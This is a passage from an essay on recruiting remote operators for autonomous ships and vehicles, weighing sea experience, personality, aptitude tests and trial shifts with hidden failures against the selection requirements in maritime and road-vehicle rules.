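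Moving captains ashore eases the shortage only if one captain can handle several ships, or if a job close to home keeps people who would otherwise leave. How many ships a captain can handle depends on how much mental effort supervision takes, so a company that underestimates this effort will also overestimate how far remote control can solve its recruitment problem.

Training newcomers would enlarge the pool of candidates. Royal Navy (2021) describes a plan for apprenticeships in operating remote and autonomous vessels, beginning with a working group to identify the basic skills. Mallam (2023) expects that some future operators may never have worked at sea. Unless their training taught them manual skills, they would have none to fall back on, which was Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators.

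Different jobs in the same control room may need different people. Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023) propose in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?* that the supervision of automated road vehicles be divided between a dispatcher, who monitors and coordinates the fleet, and a teleoperator, who approves manoeuvres or takes control. The dispatcher mainly needs to coordinate well. The teleoperator has to understand the scene quickly from maps, vehicle data and cameras, and cope with sudden stress after what may be a long quiet period. No such control centres existed for them to study, so they drew these requirements from earlier literature and a workshop with developers. They did not test whether people with these qualities do the job better.

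### How much does task experience help?

Task experience does not guarantee good supervision, but it could still be quite useful for selecting operators. Gamers intervened as well as navigators in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. A difference of that size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between background and performance, which would be unusually strong for anything an employer can learn about an applicant.

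Chan's experiment with the drifting compass suggests that being qualified helps. Half of each group watched each training video, so the results can be combined. Based on the breakdown that fits Chan's percentages, 13 of the 30 qualified officers recognised the fault, compared with 5 of the 30 people still working towards the qualification. The difference is of borderline statistical significance (p of about 0.05 by an exact test) and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29.

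On these figures, hiring only qualified officers would raise the share of operators who notice such a fault from 17% to 43%, but more than half would still miss it. Even the less qualified group had at least a year of watchkeeping experience, so we can infer little from this comparison about gamers or complete newcomers.

Sea time is relevant to selecting a remote operator. A certificate shows that a candidate can navigate, but an employer still has to find out whether she keeps checking a ship that has had no problems for three hours.

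### Confidence and enthusiasm

In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices seemed more confident than intermediates, but the intermediates' interventions helped the robot more. An interviewer who chose the most confident applicants would therefore have picked the novices.

Enthusiasm for automation is no better a sign of readiness. The Tesla owners in the Dutch motorway experiment, who were presumably keen on automation, rated their workload as low even on the busy road, where automation slowed their responses. An applicant who likes automation may also expect an easy job.

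This advice is an inference from two small studies, with 19 confidence ratings and eight Tesla owners, and neither study followed job applicants into work. Enthusiasm is not a reason to reject someone, either. The owners' responses slowed no more than the newcomers' did, and a person who enjoys the technology may learn its quirks faster and stay in the job longer. An employer should give confidence and enthusiasm little weight, whether for or against an applicant.

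### What can tests predict?

Research on the aptitude of remote operators is scarce, and no published test seems to have been validated against the failures that working remote operators miss. The best available guide is general research on hiring. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-estimated how strongly selection methods correlate with later job performance across many occupations.

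The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that, of two applicants who take the same test, the one who scores higher will also do the job better. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. A correlation of zero gives a chance of 50%.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer does the job better |
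|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work-sample test | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness (personality) | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 52% |

These figures are averages over very different jobs, and performance usually meant a manager's rating. A manager in a control centre might rate a friendly, punctual operator highly without knowing how often she checks her ships. The last row compares people with more and fewer years of experience, so it does not show that ten years at sea are no more useful than none.

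Small advantages add up over many hires. If a company has 40 applicants for ten jobs and hires the ten with the best scores on a work-sample test, the average recruit should be about 0.4 standard deviations better than the average applicant, or better than about 66% of applicants. If the company chose by years of experience alone, the average recruit would be better than only 53% or 54%. For any single decision, though, even the best method in the table is wrong more than a third of the time.

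Working memory is plausibly worth testing, because a supervisor has to remember the state of several vehicles while dealing with one. Working-memory scores tend to correlate with general cognitive ability, so 0.31 may be a rough guide to how well such a test could work. A company should not assume the test works better than that until it has compared its own operators' scores with what they notice and miss.

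Tests of sustained attention look even more relevant, since they require people to watch for rare signals, but applicants know they are being tested. Almost anyone who wants the job will concentrate for half an hour, but the employer wants to know whether they will still concentrate on an ordinary night six months later. Applicants also know exactly where to look during the test, while an operator with six ships has to decide for herself. A good score therefore shows much less than a poor one, which may be informative because someone who can't stay attentive under these conditions will probably struggle on shift.

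Selecting for conscientiousness has a similar problem. People who describe themselves as careful may well check more often, but applicants can guess which answers an employer prefers. Even if everyone answered honestly, a correlation of 0.19 would be too weak to justify rejecting someone.

### A trial shift

A work-sample test lets the employer watch the applicant do something close to the job. The test could reuse the session from the proposed training exercise, which includes one silent failure. Assessors would also have to count needless interventions, since an applicant could otherwise pass by intervening constantly.

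One automation failure is too few to judge a candidate by. Suppose a good supervisor notices 80% of failures and a poor one notices 50%. A test with one failure would pass the poor supervisor half the time. If the test had five failures and required candidates to notice at least four, the poor supervisor would pass only 19% of the time, and the good one would pass 74% of the time.

The employer can't put all five failures into one session, because the applicant would soon expect them and the session would no longer resemble a quiet shift. Five sessions per applicant would be expensive. It would be cheaper to screen out the weakest applicants with one session and spread further unannounced failures over the recruits' training and probation. Counting checks also helps, because an applicant makes dozens of them even when nothing goes wrong.

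The trial shift could include a question about the applicant's own mental load. Asking her to rate how demanding the work will be would reveal little, because she can guess that "very" is the safe answer. The employer could instead ask her to forecast her response times and checks, as in the training exercise, and compare her forecasts with measurements. Nobody has shown that people who forecast accurately go on to supervise well, so for now the result should guide her training rather than decide whether she gets the job. An applicant who has never supervised anything may also forecast badly at first and improve after a week.

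### What the rules require

International rules for ships favour people with a mariner's qualifications. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, and the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 July. The code is voluntary for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), member states expect to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

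Under the code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), remote operators should be qualified at least to the standard set by the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. They should also be trained in remote operations, show that they can perform their assigned functions, and be familiar with the particular ship and control centre. Gamers and newcomers are not excluded, but they would first have to meet the same standard as mariners.

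Under the code, companies should design watchkeeping duties so that operators stay attentive, employ enough people to avoid fatigue, and give each operator time to understand the situation before she takes over a watch. The chapters on manning and remote operations do not call for testing whether a person can sustain supervision or judge her own mental load. An examiner could test sustained supervision as part of the general demonstration of ability, but is not obliged to.

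The code also lets national authorities count remote work as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. This makes it easier to keep qualified people ashore, but an operator may then hold a valid certificate after many years without handling a ship from its bridge, with manual skills that have faded in the way Bainbridge described.

EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, comes closer to treating monitoring as a skill of its own. Its list of competences for remote operators includes a separate module for navigators on keeping a safe monitoring watch over a fleet.

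German road rules distinguish between technical supervisors, who oversee vehicles that drive themselves, and remote drivers, who steer. The law on autonomous driving dates from July 2021 and the regulation that completed it from July 2022, according to the transport ministry's draft remote-driving rules (BMDV, *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*, 2024). Schwindt and colleagues write that the bill behind the 2021 law requires the technical supervisor to be a human who can approve manoeuvres or switch the automation off, and allows them to do so from a control centre.

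A remote driver in Germany must meet personal requirements and work from within the country. The law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* explains that a permit may also set staffing conditions, such as an additional safety supervisor at the control station. A second person might catch a colleague's lapse, but this does not help an employer identify the applicants least likely to lapse.

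In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers license companies to oversee journeys in which nobody on board is responsible for driving. The Act leaves the details of licensing to later regulations and sets no aptitude test for the staff who oversee these journeys.

Britain has a much more detailed scheme for ships. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) requires candidates to already hold a recognised maritime certificate. They take a course of at least 40 hours, then stand watch in a control centre for at least 120 hours over 15 days or more. They can then take a second 40-hour course for management roles if they complete a book of practical tasks and obtain testimonials from the company and the ship's master.

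An employer can learn more about a recruit from those 120 hours than from any interview. But the scheme sets a minimum time on watch and no minimum number of real failures. If failures occurred at random once every 200 hours on average, 55% of candidates would finish their 120 hours without meeting one outside a drill.
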